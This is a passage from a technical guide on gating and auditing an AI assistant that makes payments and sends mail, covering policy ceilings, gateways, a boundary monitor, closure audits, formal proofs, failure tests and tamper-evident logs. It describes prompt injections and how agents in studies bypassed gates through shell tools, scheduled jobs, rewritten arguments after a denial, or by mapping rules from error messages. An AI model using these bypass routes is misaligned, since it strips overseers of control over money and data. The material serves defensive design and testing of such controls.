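Whatever the agent's policy contains, *q* AND *t* selects no record that *q* excludes, min(*n*, *m*) never exceeds *n*, and the shared fields all belong to *F*. If the two policies reach different decisions, the stricter one applies, with deny the strictest, then hold, then permit. The agent's policy also cannot make a call eligible if the owner's policy denied it, since that would bypass the ceiling. The order of the rules does not affect the result of any of these operations.

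The proof assumes that the software performs them. Suppose the assistant asks for invoices that are "unpaid OR overdue" and the boundary appends "AND from the office manager's suppliers" without brackets. Many databases would apply the new condition only to the overdue invoices and return unpaid ones from every supplier. Millstone and colleagues therefore require a connector to deny the call if it cannot join the conditions correctly. A similar fault occurred in their trials, where a mock data source's query handling broadened the filter in 65 cases.

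Changing a write is riskier than narrowing a read. OBPE may drop a field from an update only if the data source then leaves the stored value unchanged. It may reduce a number only where the connector declares that lower is safer. Cutting a €1,400 payment to €1,000 to stay within the firm's limit would leave the supplier €400 short, so the firm would do better to deny the payment.

The ceiling is also only as good as the owner's policy. If the owner adds a mistaken permit, OBPE faithfully enforces it.

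### A gateway that alone holds the credentials

In Kodathala's aiAuthZ, the gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Users sign each message with a secret key, and every tool call must cite the latest verified message, so an email gains no authority by claiming to come from the firm's owner. The gateway checks the user's role, the call's arguments and a rate limit, and logs its decision.

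In Kodathala's tests with two agent runtimes, the model bypassed the gateway even though the gateway ran on another machine. The built-in shell, file and web tools were still enabled, and the model used them for the sensitive action, so the gateway received no request.

Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if overlapping tools are still enabled. A stronger one puts the agent on an isolated network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is a credential broker, which keeps the bank's access key off the agent's machine. The agent puts a placeholder for the key in its tool call. If the policy allows the call, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the bank. A script that contacts the bank directly has no key, so it cannot move money.

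The broker works only if the gateway forwards calls itself. By default, aiAuthZ returns a verdict and leaves the harness to act on it, so a firm that buys the system for its broker should check whether the gateway is set to forward calls.

Kodathala's ranking suits payments better than disclosures. The assistant needs a key to move money, but once it has read the staff list, it can send the list out of the firm over any open network route. The firm therefore needs the isolated network as well as the broker. Payments and mail will stop whenever the gateway does. The gateway's machine also becomes the obvious target for attackers, because anyone who takes it over has both the policy and the keys.

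A gateway that carries all outgoing traffic has to check each message's content as well as its destination. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave a coding agent tasks inside a sandbox (a restricted environment) with no network access. They observed no harm from the attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks needed an upload. They then added a mediator outside the sandbox that delivered requests to approved addresses. This restored the legitimate uploads but also let through attacks that put a secret into a request to the same approved service. A content check stopped some of these disclosures, but two attacks in the larger set got past it by sending the secret in a slightly different form.

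The firm's rule on personal data lets the accountant, as an approved recipient, receive any personal data, including medical notes that the accountant has no reason to have. A better rule would specify which kinds of data each recipient may receive.

Neither signed messages nor the broker would stop the assistant's €640 payment to an attacker, because the assistant requests it under the manager's real authority. In Kodathala's banking test, the gateway used a list of known payees to block all seven attacker-directed calls that the models made, but it also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

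### A monitor at the system's boundary

Toyoda and colleagues derive that a kernel monitor can in principle check 13 of the 15 routes, but in practice it checks only operations for which someone has installed a hook. The one kernel-level product they ran missed every tool call in their workload. A kernel monitor also works with details such as file paths and network addresses, and has no record of which tool or session an operation belongs to.

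*Kairos* runs the agent in a small virtual machine and the monitor on the host, outside the agent's operating system. The virtual machine's only ways out are its working folder, network connection and terminal. The monitor receives the same kind of event whether the agent acts through a tool call or a script it wrote. It also decrypts web traffic to inspect the content. The design assumes that the virtual machine has no other exit. It also assumes that the company serving the model does not help the attacker, because the monitor lets traffic to that company through.

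From this position, the monitor can guarantee three things even if the agent is fully hostile: every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no refused effect becomes visible outside. Whether the monitor releases the right effects depends on its policy.

That policy can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the printer, and the account number appears only in the invoice email. When the assistant sends the bank a transfer request, the policy checks the source of the values that determine the request. The firm has not declared incoming email a trusted source, so the account number doesn't qualify as trusted, but no rule forbids the transfer either. The monitor therefore holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can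 keep working.

A person or another language model, called the oracle, later releases or refuses the transfer. The oracle must decide before the task ends and before anything based on the stand-in reply leaves the virtual machine. It receives the manager's task, the origin of each value and a record of the agent's actions.

Waiting can reveal evidence that was not available at first. In an example from *Kairos*, a web guide tells a coding agent to install a script that will run whenever the agent commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so the monitor holds the new file without refusing it. When the agent next commits, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, and the policy refuses that request. This attempt gives the oracle good reason to discard the script.

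The monitor can hold file changes in a separate copy and later merge or discard them. It can also delay a request, such as a payment, if the agent doesn't need a real answer yet. But the oracle must decide immediately on a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the page to continue. If the oracle refuses a delayed payment, the agent's context still contains a reply about a payment that never happened, so the monitor must notify the agent that the payment was refused.

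The oracle reads untrusted text and could be manipulated by an injection, so *Kairos* lets it release only effects on which the policy deferred a decision. The oracle can never override a refusal. If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated email, banking and similar applications, *Kairos* reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with the defence and 82.7% without it. When the monitor refused everything its policy could not approve, attack success stayed about the same, but task completion without attacks fell to 42.7%. The policy therefore provided most of the security, and holding effects for the oracle restored task completion.

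Results were worse in harder conditions. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent completed 37.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without the defence. This was partly because later steps often needed the real result of a held action. On another benchmark, attacks that a model rewrote to get past *Kairos* succeeded in 8.8% of cases. These attacks succeeded on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

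These benchmarks simulate their tools, so the monitor received named tool calls through an adapter. At a real boundary, it would have to work out from a web request that the agent was transferring €640 to a particular account. The results therefore test the monitor's decisions with better information than it would have in use. A tool-level gate has that information but covers fewer routes, so the two are complementary. The firm could sensibly use a gateway that can interpret transfer requests and holds the bank key, inside a network boundary that leaves the gateway as the only exit.

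### Mistakes that undo a well-placed gate

The manager approves a payment to a particular recipient for a particular amount. If the gate records only that "a transfer" was approved, the agent can change the account number afterwards. AGATE ties each approval to the session and to a fingerprint of the tool and its exact arguments, so a changed recipient needs a new approval. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses, though AGATE separately prompts again when certain actions repeat. One use is safer for a payment. Millstone and colleagues' production system also ties an approval to the approver and the policy version. Their released prototype holds calls but never resumes them, so their trials don't cover resuming a call.

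A denial should cover more than the exact arguments the gate rejected. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, AGATE denied a request because its content matched an untrusted source. The agent rewrote the arguments, and a later call to a simulated mailbox-deletion tool went through. Broader matching can also block harmless actions, and AGATE's content checks already produced denials in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

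Many gates also fail open, letting the action through when the gate breaks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run an operator's script, called a hook, before each tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, the call normally goes ahead if the script crashes, times out, has a mistyped path or exits with code 1. Code 1 is the conventional Unix signal for failure, but the code for blocking a call is 2. Since version 2.1.295, operators can set a hook so that its failure blocks the call. Users can switch off hooks in their own settings but not those an administrator manages centrally. An operator can test the failure setting in a minute by removing the script and checking whether the agent can still run a harmless command.

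Removing a tool from the list that the model receives does not disable the tool. If a firm removes its transfer tool from the list, the model can still produce a call with that name, perhaps because an email mentioned it, and the harness may carry it out. OBPE can tailor the list to each agent, but it still enforces the policy on every call.

A detailed refusal can reveal the rules to an attacker. aiAuthZ returns a specific reason to the caller, such as the file path that a rule protects. This helps an honest agent correct itself, but it also helps an agent under an attacker's influence map the rules. OBPE returns only an opaque failure, but *ActPlane* reports that opaque errors from the operating system confuse agents. *Kairos* returns a message that identifies the withheld effect and confirms that the rest of the task still stands, which helps the agent return to the user's request after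 an injection has diverted it. The firm could do the same and record the rule's name only in the log.

Permitted responses can also leak information. In one OBPE trial, an agent searched on an email field that the boundary had masked. The boundary removed every address from the response but left in the number of matching records, which the agent used to learn about the hidden addresses.

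## Verifying that the gate cannot be bypassed

Before the firm connects the assistant to its real bank account, somebody should check whether anything can bypass the gate. They should first list every route to each protected effect, then put each route behind the gate or remove it, prove as much as possible about the gate, and finally break parts of the system to see whether anything gets through. The later steps depend on the list being complete, because a proof about the transfer tool doesn't rule out transfers made through an unlisted shell.

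### The closure condition

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, give a precise test for such a list. Their system, SpecHarness, turns written task requirements into checks outside the agent. It claims to prevent a forbidden action only if that action passes a closure audit. For the audit, they draw a graph of what the agent can use: tools, the wrappers around them, ways to start other programs, and places to store files. An action *a* passes if

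¬∃*p* [ Reachable(*p*) ∧ EffectEq(*p*, *a*) ∧ BypassesAuth(*p*, *a*) ]

In words, the agent cannot reach any path *p* that has an effect equivalent to *a* and avoids the authorization procedure for *a*. The condition concerns effects, so it covers a path even if none of the tools on that path are related to payments.

Let *a* be moving money out of the firm's account, and let *p* be a shell script that contacts the bank directly. If the assistant's machine holds the bank key and can connect to the bank, *p* is reachable. The script moves money, so its effect is equivalent to that of *a*. Because it also bypasses the gate in front of the transfer tool, the audit fails however good the gate's rules are.

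The firm can't change what the script would do at the bank, so it has to make one of the other two parts false. It can remove the path by taking away the shell or the key, or it can force all traffic to the bank through the gate so the script can't avoid authorization.

The 15 routes that Toyoda and colleagues listed are a good starting point for the rest of the audit. For payments, the firm's list might begin like this:

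| Route by which money could leave | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer tool | Passes through the gate | Keep it and test it |
| Shell script that contacts the bank | Avoids the gate | Keep the key at the gateway and block the network route |
| Job that the shell schedules for later | Avoids the gate, and may run after revocation | The same, and remove access to the scheduler |
| Backup connection to the bank, kept for outages | May have no gate at all | Put the same gate in front of it or switch it off |
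| Change to the gate's rules or counters | Turns a forbidden transfer into a permitted one | Store them where the agent cannot write |
| Email asking the accountant to pay | Reaches the bank through a person | Have the accountant confirm such requests with the manager |

A graph of software would not include the accountant, which is a reason to have someone who knows the business read the list. No program can determine whether the email has an "equivalent effect", because that depends on what the accountant does with it. The firm needs another list for personal data that includes email, web requests and the reference line of a transfer.

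### Stress tests of the closure audit

Li, Ma and colleagues ran 1,628 test cases against the paths they considered, and 11 got past authorization. All 11 were among the 748 cases that tried indirect routes. Subprocesses accounted for 4 bypasses in 132 cases, path handling for 3 in 264, and alternate paths and fallback paths each for 2 in 176. The other 880 cases tried direct access, malformed requests, or authorization tokens that were out of date or had the wrong scope, and none got through. An auditor with limited time should probably spend most of it on the indirect routes.

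All 11 bypasses were on surfaces for which the paper does not claim that bypass is impossible. But finding a bypass is itself a reason to exclude a surface from that claim, so the lack of bypasses on the remaining surfaces is partly a result of the exclusions. It doesn't show how many bypasses a new set of tests would find. Excluding a surface that fails is right, but a firm that wants to estimate the remaining risk then needs to test new cases. The number of cases depends on the bypass rate it wants to rule out.

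The audit also narrowed the claim to 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements (44%), those concerning surfaces that passed. For the other 140, SpecHarness lets the agent act in an isolated area and checks the result before accepting it. That works for a draft file, which the agent can correct, but not for a bank transfer. If a payment route fails the audit, the firm should therefore close it rather than rely on checking afterwards.

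Even for the surfaces that passed, the claim holds only if the graph contains every reachable path and the people who built it judged correctly which effects are equivalent. The claim does not cover undeclared external channels, compromised components inside the trusted boundary, faulty validators, or effects the system cannot observe.

### A verified core and the software around it

Unlike a set of tests, a proof can cover every possible input, though only for the part of the system that it describes.

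*Agenra* presents a policy language whose enforcement core runs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The core checks each proposed call against data labels, permitted resources and remaining quotas. Many of the proofs are about the same functions that run in deployment, so they don't depend on a separate model that might differ from the real code. They establish that the core allows an effect only if both the user's permissions and the application's ceiling cover it, that no permission exceeds its quota, and that an argument came from the operation the policy requires. The firm could use this last property to require that an account number come from its payee register and not from an email.

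The software around the core has no such proof. Python code translates the policy, passes calls to the core and then invokes the tool, and it must invoke exactly the operation and arguments that the core checked. Scanners must classify content correctly, and human reviewers must judge well, because the core checks that an approval exists but not whether it was wise. Each tool's declaration must also list everything the tool does. In one experiment, a batch tool's declaration omitted some of its effects, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion even though the core had correctly checked the effects it was given.

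The proof also assumes complete mediation. The boundary between agent and monitor relies on object identity inside one Python process, which does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The proof therefore does not cover an agent that can run its own code in that process, and the firm would need the closure audit and some form of isolation to rule out a bypass.

Changes to the policy need checking too, because widening a permission can block legitimate work as well as allow duplicate payments. Suppose the assistant has two permissions, each good for one payment. The first covers the landlord and the second covers the printer, so the assistant can pay each of them once. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either recipient. The core always uses the first permission that fits, so if the assistant pays the printer first, it uses up the wider permission and can't pay the landlord. It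 could also use the second permission to pay the printer again.

*Agenra* includes a checker that certifies a revision only if every sequence of calls that worked before still works. On 51 revisions written for the study, the checker certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. It does not test whether a revision allows new harm. For example, raising a send quota from one to two preserved every workflow but also allowed a second send, so the firm has to check separately for forbidden actions that a revision makes possible.

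### A guarantee for every possible agent

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give the agent more of the work. The agent must attach a proof to each tool call, showing that the call keeps to an agreed set of clauses. A gate called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The Airlock also writes the statement that needs proving, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. For a call with input *i* in state *s*, the main part of that statement is

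∀*s*′ ( D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ C(*s*′) )

D is a model of the tool. It holds for every state *s*′ that the call might lead to, including states while the call is still running. C holds if a state satisfies the clauses, so the statement requires every possible outcome to satisfy them. The model must also allow at least one outcome, because otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would pass trivially. Since the agent sees only part of the state, its proof has to work for every compliant state that fits what it sees.

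Suppose the printer has received €640 today, the assistant proposes another €360, and the firm's €1,000 ceiling includes bank fees of up to €5. Under the model, the total could reach €1,005, so the statement that the payment stays within the ceiling is false and no valid proof exists. A transfer of €355 would pass. But if the model's author forgot the fee, the assistant could give a valid proof that €360 is within the ceiling, and the Airlock would accept it even though the real total could reach €1,005.

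The main theorem is that the protection holds from the start of the contract until it closes, for every agent, even a hostile one, and any requests and proofs it submits. This requires mediating every operation the agent requests and isolating the agent, which means giving it no other way to affect the outside world, the records or a tool that is already running.

Checking the requested calls is not enough if the assistant can still reach the bank through its shell. Suppose the shell sends the printer another €500 while the Airlock carries out an approved €355 transfer. If the records include the extra payment, the tool's model no longer covers everything that can happen during the call. The firm could widen the model to include whatever a hostile agent might do through the shell, but then any call could end in a violation, so the Airlock could approve nothing. If the records omit the extra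 payment, they show a total within the ceiling even though the total at the bank is above it.

Isolation avoids all of this. The designers can work out what each tool does without running an agent, and the result holds for any agent, so changing the model doesn't require new proofs about the tools. Isolation is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because an agent could keep direct access to some service if the tool models covered everything the agent could do there and the rules still held.

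Ciliberto and colleagues checked their formal results in Lean, but the results rest on seven assumptions about the deployment. For the payments assistant, they would look roughly like this:

| Assumption | What it means for the assistant | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | No false statement about a transfer gets through | A small, widely used proof checker |
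| Tool models cover every effect | Fees, late charges and failed transfers are in the model | The bank's terms and tests |
| Start-up and background control keep the rules | The day's counter is right when the Airlock starts | A proof about the control routine |
| The Airlock runs as designed | The amount it sends is the amount it checked | Code review and verification of the running software |
| Records describe the outside world | The ledger accounts for every payment the bank will make | A bank that accepts orders only with the gateway's key |
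| The clauses express the intended protection | The rules forbid payments to thieves as well as large payments | The firm's own judgment |
| The agent is isolated | The shell has no route to the bank | A sandbox and the closure audit |

The paper suggests four ways to handle such conditions: prove them, assign them to a named party, reduce the risk with tests or monitoring, or openly accept the risk. A firm could use these options for any gate, with or without formal proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation open, including whether agents can find proofs in time and at a reasonable cost. An agent that can't find a proof can't act, so weak proof search would block legitimate work.

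### Breaking the gate on purpose

A gate can also fail because part of the installation is missing or has stopped. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends testing this with a failure experiment, in which the tester makes each of the gate's dependencies fail in turn and follows the action through to its effect.

Two of Jarmak's own gates show why. An approval queue was supposed to hold certain actions until a person decided on them. Missing components let scripts bypass the queue, and unvalidated command construction weakened the link between the proposal a person reviewed and the command that ran. A hook was supposed to block code changes until there was a reproducible failure to fix, but it stopped enforcing anything when a program it needed was missing. An inventory of installed safeguards would have counted both gates as present. Two cases from one engineer's systems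 can't show how common such failures are.

The firm should run these tests against a mock bank or the bank's test system, because a failed test on the real account would move real money. It should begin with a permitted payment and confirm that the money arrives. Otherwise, a later result of "no transfer" might only mean that the test setup is broken. The tester then introduces one fault at a time and checks the balance at the test bank each time, because an error message from the gate or a statement from the agent is not enough to show that no money moved.

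| Fault | Result to check |
|---|---|
| Stop the policy service, then request a transfer | No money moves, and the request gets a fresh check when the service returns |
| Remove a program or file that the gate needs | No money moves |
| Delay an approval until it has expired | The late approval does not release the transfer |
| Change the amount or recipient after approval | The gate asks for a new approval |
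| Submit a used approval again | No money moves |
| Revoke access while an email is waiting | The email does not go out |
| Restart the gate after a €640 payment, then request €400 for the same recipient | The gate refuses, because its counter survived the restart |
| Cut the connection before the bank's reply arrives | The counter includes the payment, and a retry does not pay twice |
| Reject a transfer, then try every other route on the list | No money moves by any route |

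A lost reply is the difficult case because the gate can't determine whether the bank has paid. *Agenra* deducts from the quota before it calls the tool and doesn't restore the quota if the tool fails. With the same approach, the firm's counter would sometimes be too high and block a legitimate payment, but a failure could never create extra allowance.

Some routes will escape both the list and the tests, so once the assistant is running, the firm should also compare the bank's statements with the gate's log.

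### Measured protection in shipped products

Many operators will rely on an agent product's built-in protections instead of building their own. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked 40 coding-agent harnesses for ten security mechanisms, a total of 400 combinations. It confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 combinations and absent in 83, and could not determine either for the other 112. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 do nothing until the user turns them on. For closed-source products, 69 of 130 combinations remained undetermined, so a buyer may not be able to tell from public material whether a protection exists or is active.

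They then ran 2,500 trials on six harnesses, using 23 coding tasks with malicious material planted in the working environment. Automatic checks looked for specific harmful effects and, separately, for completed parts of the legitimate task. The rates below are the share of harm checks that found a harmful effect and the share of task checks that found a completed part. They cover only the harnesses where the researchers could test a mechanism both off and on.

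| Mechanism | Attack success, off → on | Legitimate work, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| File path restriction | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
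| Restrictions on untrusted projects | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100.0% → 80.0% |
| Prompt-injection filter (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each mechanism was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the table does not rank the mechanisms. In particular, the result for lists of forbidden commands does not show that they are safer than lists of allowed commands.

The averages also hide large differences between products. Path restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme. Attack success stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and fell by only 2.5 percentage points in Qwen Code. An operator who checks only that path restriction is on therefore learns very little about what it stops.

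Zhu and colleagues found that some attacks still succeeded because permitted tools or commands let the agent perform the forbidden operation another way, which is the failure the closure audit looks for. Network isolation removed a whole route and nearly eliminated attacks in the tasks where it was used, but legitimate work also needed the network. Of the 162 additional task checks that failed with isolation on, 161 required network access.

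The remaining mechanism, automatic approval, removes a gate. When the harness skipped its confirmation requests, the attack success rate rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, and the completion rate for legitimate work rose from 77.1% to 95.4%. In the comparison runs, a second language model answered the requests, so the result doesn't measure how well people would have answered them.

All the trials used one model, GLM-5.2, in containers with simulated services, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences. The rates could be quite different for another model or a determined attacker, so they can't replace a test of the payments assistant. Zhu and colleagues advise harness providers to test alternative paths to protected operations and to repeat the tests after any change to tool routing or permissions, which for the firm would include giving the assistant even one new tool.

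## Building a log that reveals tampering

Comparing the bank's statements with the gate's log only helps if nobody has changed the log since the gate wrote it. An attacker who has taken over the assistant, an employee who approved a bad payment, or the firm itself in a dispute with a supplier may want to change it. Nobody can stop the owner of a disk from overwriting it, so the practical aim is to make every change detectable.

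### What an entry must hold

Months after a payment, an auditor should be able to work out from the log what the assistant requested, which rules the gate applied and what the bank did. The entry for the printer's invoice might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 2, at 09:14:07 | Puts events in order |
| Agent and its version | Payments assistant 2.1 | Links a change in behavior to an update |
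| User | Office manager | Identifies whose authority the agent used |
| Tool and arguments, or a digest of them | Transfer, €640, printer's account | Records the request |
| Rule version | 13 | Lets an auditor repeat the decision |
| Decision and reason | Allow, €640 of €1,000 used | Shows how the gate applied the rules |
| Approver | None required | Identifies the person responsible, if any |
| Outcome | Bank's confirmation number | Connects the entry to the bank's records |

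*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log with separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the resulting change. If a faulty tool turns €640 into €6,400, those fields will differ. The log also records which documents the agent had read, so an investigator can trace a strange payment back to the email that prompted it. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning raises privacy concerns and model providers may forbid logging it.

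Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In one of their simulated incidents, a text search for a particular gate decision returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions, goes further and stores the result of each rule the gate evaluated.

The log should include denied calls, even though they change nothing in the world. Without them, the firm could not count bypass attempts or show that the gate had ever stopped anything. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format still in draft, requires the recorder to write each denial before the action could have run. A denial written afterwards is no evidence that the gate enforced it. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft also requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the system.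 The firm could do this for every transfer, with one entry for the gate's decision and another for the bank's reply.

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, makes the opposite choice about denials. Zhang's system, PunkGo, runs on the user's own computer and checks and records agents' actions, but it writes no entry when an agent tries something outside its permissions. Zhang argues that every attempt uses up part of the agent's budget, which limits probing. In the steps the paper describes, however, PunkGo rejects such an action before deducting anything from the budget, so probing would use up no budget and leave no record. Zhang mentions logging rejections as an optional extension, which the firm would need.

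The log should also have an entry for every change to the rules. Suppose somebody adds a thief's account to the list of approved payees at 09:50, the assistant pays it at 09:51, and somebody removes it at 09:52. A log of tool calls alone would show only an ordinary permitted payment. Entries for the two changes would identify who made them.

### A hash chain on five entries

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, also called a digest. All three systems compared below use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

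In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. *NovaFabric* (2026), which presents another log for agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

The table shows five entries from the assistant's morning, with one entry per action for simplicity. The fingerprints are invented and cut to four characters.

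| No. | Time | Entry | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Manager adds the printer to the payee list | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14 | Transfer of €640 to the printer, allowed | 7c1e | a94d |
| 3 | 09:26 | Email of the staff list to an unknown address, denied | a94d | 51c8 |
| 4 | 09:41 | Transfer of €400 to the printer, denied | 51c8 | e36f |
| 5 | 09:48 | Transfer of €900 to the landlord, allowed | e36f | 0b72 |

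An auditor checks the log by recomputing each fingerprint, starting at the top. The auditor's software must turn each entry into exactly the same bytes as the gate did, since "€640" and "€640.00" have different fingerprints. For this reason, Sharif prescribes a fixed encoding, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues.

Suppose somebody changes "staff list" to "price list" in entry 3. The auditor recomputes that entry's fingerprint and gets 9d05, which doesn't match the stored 51c8. If the person who made the change also replaces the stored value with 9d05, the check fails at entry 4, which still has 51c8 as its previous fingerprint.

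Deleting entry 3 also breaks the chain. Entry 4 now follows entry 2, whose fingerprint is a94d, but entry 4 still refers to 51c8. The entry numbers also jump from 2 to 4.

In Sharif's format, each entry stores the previous entry's fingerprint but not its own, so nothing covers the last entry until another one follows. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain of this kind by tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed both edits and deletions at nine positions, but neither at the final event.

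### Cut endings and full rewrites

If somebody deletes entries 4 and 5, the remaining three entries form a chain in which every fingerprint is correct. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with a similar log, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. An auditor who has only the log can't distinguish a shortened log from one that recorded less activity. This gap is serious because an intruder's own actions are usually the latest entries.

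A person who controls the store can rewrite the log. They could change entry 3, compute its new fingerprint, put that into entry 4, and repeat this for every later entry. Computing a fingerprint requires no secret, so the new chain passes every check.

A keyed hash makes the log harder to rewrite because the gate mixes a secret key into each fingerprint. An intruder who can write to the store but doesn't have the key can't produce valid replacements. But the auditor needs the same key to check the log, and could therefore forge entries too. A digital signature avoids this because the gate signs with a private key and anyone can check the result with the public one. With either method, someone who steals the gate's key can rewrite the whole log.

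Schneier and Kelsey limited the damage from a stolen key by changing the key as the log grows and destroying the old ones. According to *VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable chat transcripts, this prevents an attacker who takes over the logging machine from altering earlier entries without detection. The attacker can still write false entries after the takeover.

Keys and signatures on individual entries don't reveal when the end of a log has been cut off, because the remaining entries are all genuine. To detect this, the gate can write a checkpoint, an authenticated statement of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries so far. If a checkpoint records five entries and the log has only three, entries are missing. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also includes its safety counters in each checkpoint. The firm could include its daily payment totals,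 so that nobody could give the assistant a second allowance by restoring an old copy of the totals.

If the checkpoint is in the same store as the log, however, somebody can delete the last entries and the last checkpoint. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that nobody can remove checkpoints once the system has written them. One way to justify that assumption is an anchor, a copy of the log's latest fingerprint and length held by a party who cannot change the log.

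| Measure | Rewrite by someone without the key | Rewrite by someone with the key | Cut ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Keyed hash or signature | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Checkpoint in the same store | Detected | Missed | Detected, unless the checkpoint goes too |
| Anchor held elsewhere | Detected up to the anchor | Detected up to the anchor | Detected up to the anchor |

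### The window between anchors

Suppose the gate emails an anchor to the firm's outside accountant every half hour. The 09:30 anchor is "3 entries, 51c8". If somebody later rewrites entry 3, the third fingerprint no longer matches the accountant's copy. If somebody deletes entry 3 and everything after it, the log has fewer entries than the anchor lists.

Entries 4 and 5 have no such protection until 10:00. At 09:55, a person who controls the store and the key could delete them, and the remaining log would still match the 09:30 anchor. More frequent anchors shorten this window but can't remove it.

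Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of publishing the anchors on a public blockchain. They group events into batches and publish one fingerprint per batch. With 100 events per batch and one event per second, the window is 100 seconds. The estimated fees per 100,000 events were $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

At 50,000 tool calls a month, the assistant makes about one call every 52 seconds, so a batch of 100 would leave a window of nearly an hour and a half. Batches of ten would cut that to about nine minutes and cost around $11 a month at the same fees. The firm could also anchor the gate's decision before each transfer and send the order to the bank only after the accountant's system confirms receipt. Nobody could then delete the authorization unnoticed after the money moved, and the accountant would have evidence that the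 decision came before the transfer.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend write-once storage for internal audits, and say a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who already agree on an auditor. They consider a public blockchain justified when the parties to a dispute can't agree on a neutral third party, but their experiments did not compare it with the other options. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), several independent witnesses sign the log's summary fingerprint so that its operator can't silently replace it.

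With any of these methods, someone has to notice when an anchor doesn't arrive, because an operator planning to rewrite the last hour of the log could delay the next anchor. The firm also has to decide what happens when the anchoring service is down. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the agent keeps working and the window for undetected changes grows. A firm that wanted to fail closed would hold payments until the service returned.

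Anchors also protect only what the gate recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that a tamper-evident log cannot reveal an event that was never logged.

### Merkle trees

With a chain, the firm needs a lot of data to prove one entry to an outsider. To connect the printer's payment to the latest anchor, the auditor needs data from every later entry. In a log of a million entries, an entry has half a million after it on average, and their digests alone take up 16 megabytes.

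A Merkle tree reduces this to a few hundred bytes. The gate hashes each entry, joins the digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one digest remains, called the root. Let L1 to L5 be the digests of the five entries, and write N12 for the hash of L1 and L2 together. The root for all five is

R5 = H( H( N12 ‖ H(L3 ‖ L4) ) ‖ L5 )

L5 has no partner, so it joins at the top.

Suppose the accountant holds R5 and wants to verify entry 3. The firm sends the entry with an inclusion proof made up of three digests, L4, N12 and L5. The accountant hashes the entry to get L3, combines it with L4, then combines the result with N12 and then with L5, and compares the final value with R5. If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the gate produced that root. The accountant doesn't need to read the other four entries.

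The proof needs at most one digest for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Zhang measured 14 digests and 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which fits this pattern.

The firm must also be able to prove that it has only added entries since an earlier anchor. At 09:30, the log had three entries and the root

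R3 = H( N12 ‖ L3 )

A consistency proof from R3 to R5 consists of the digests L3, L4, N12 and L5. The accountant computes R3 from N12 and L3, then R5 from all four digests. If both match the anchored roots, the first three entries are the same in both versions. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 digests.

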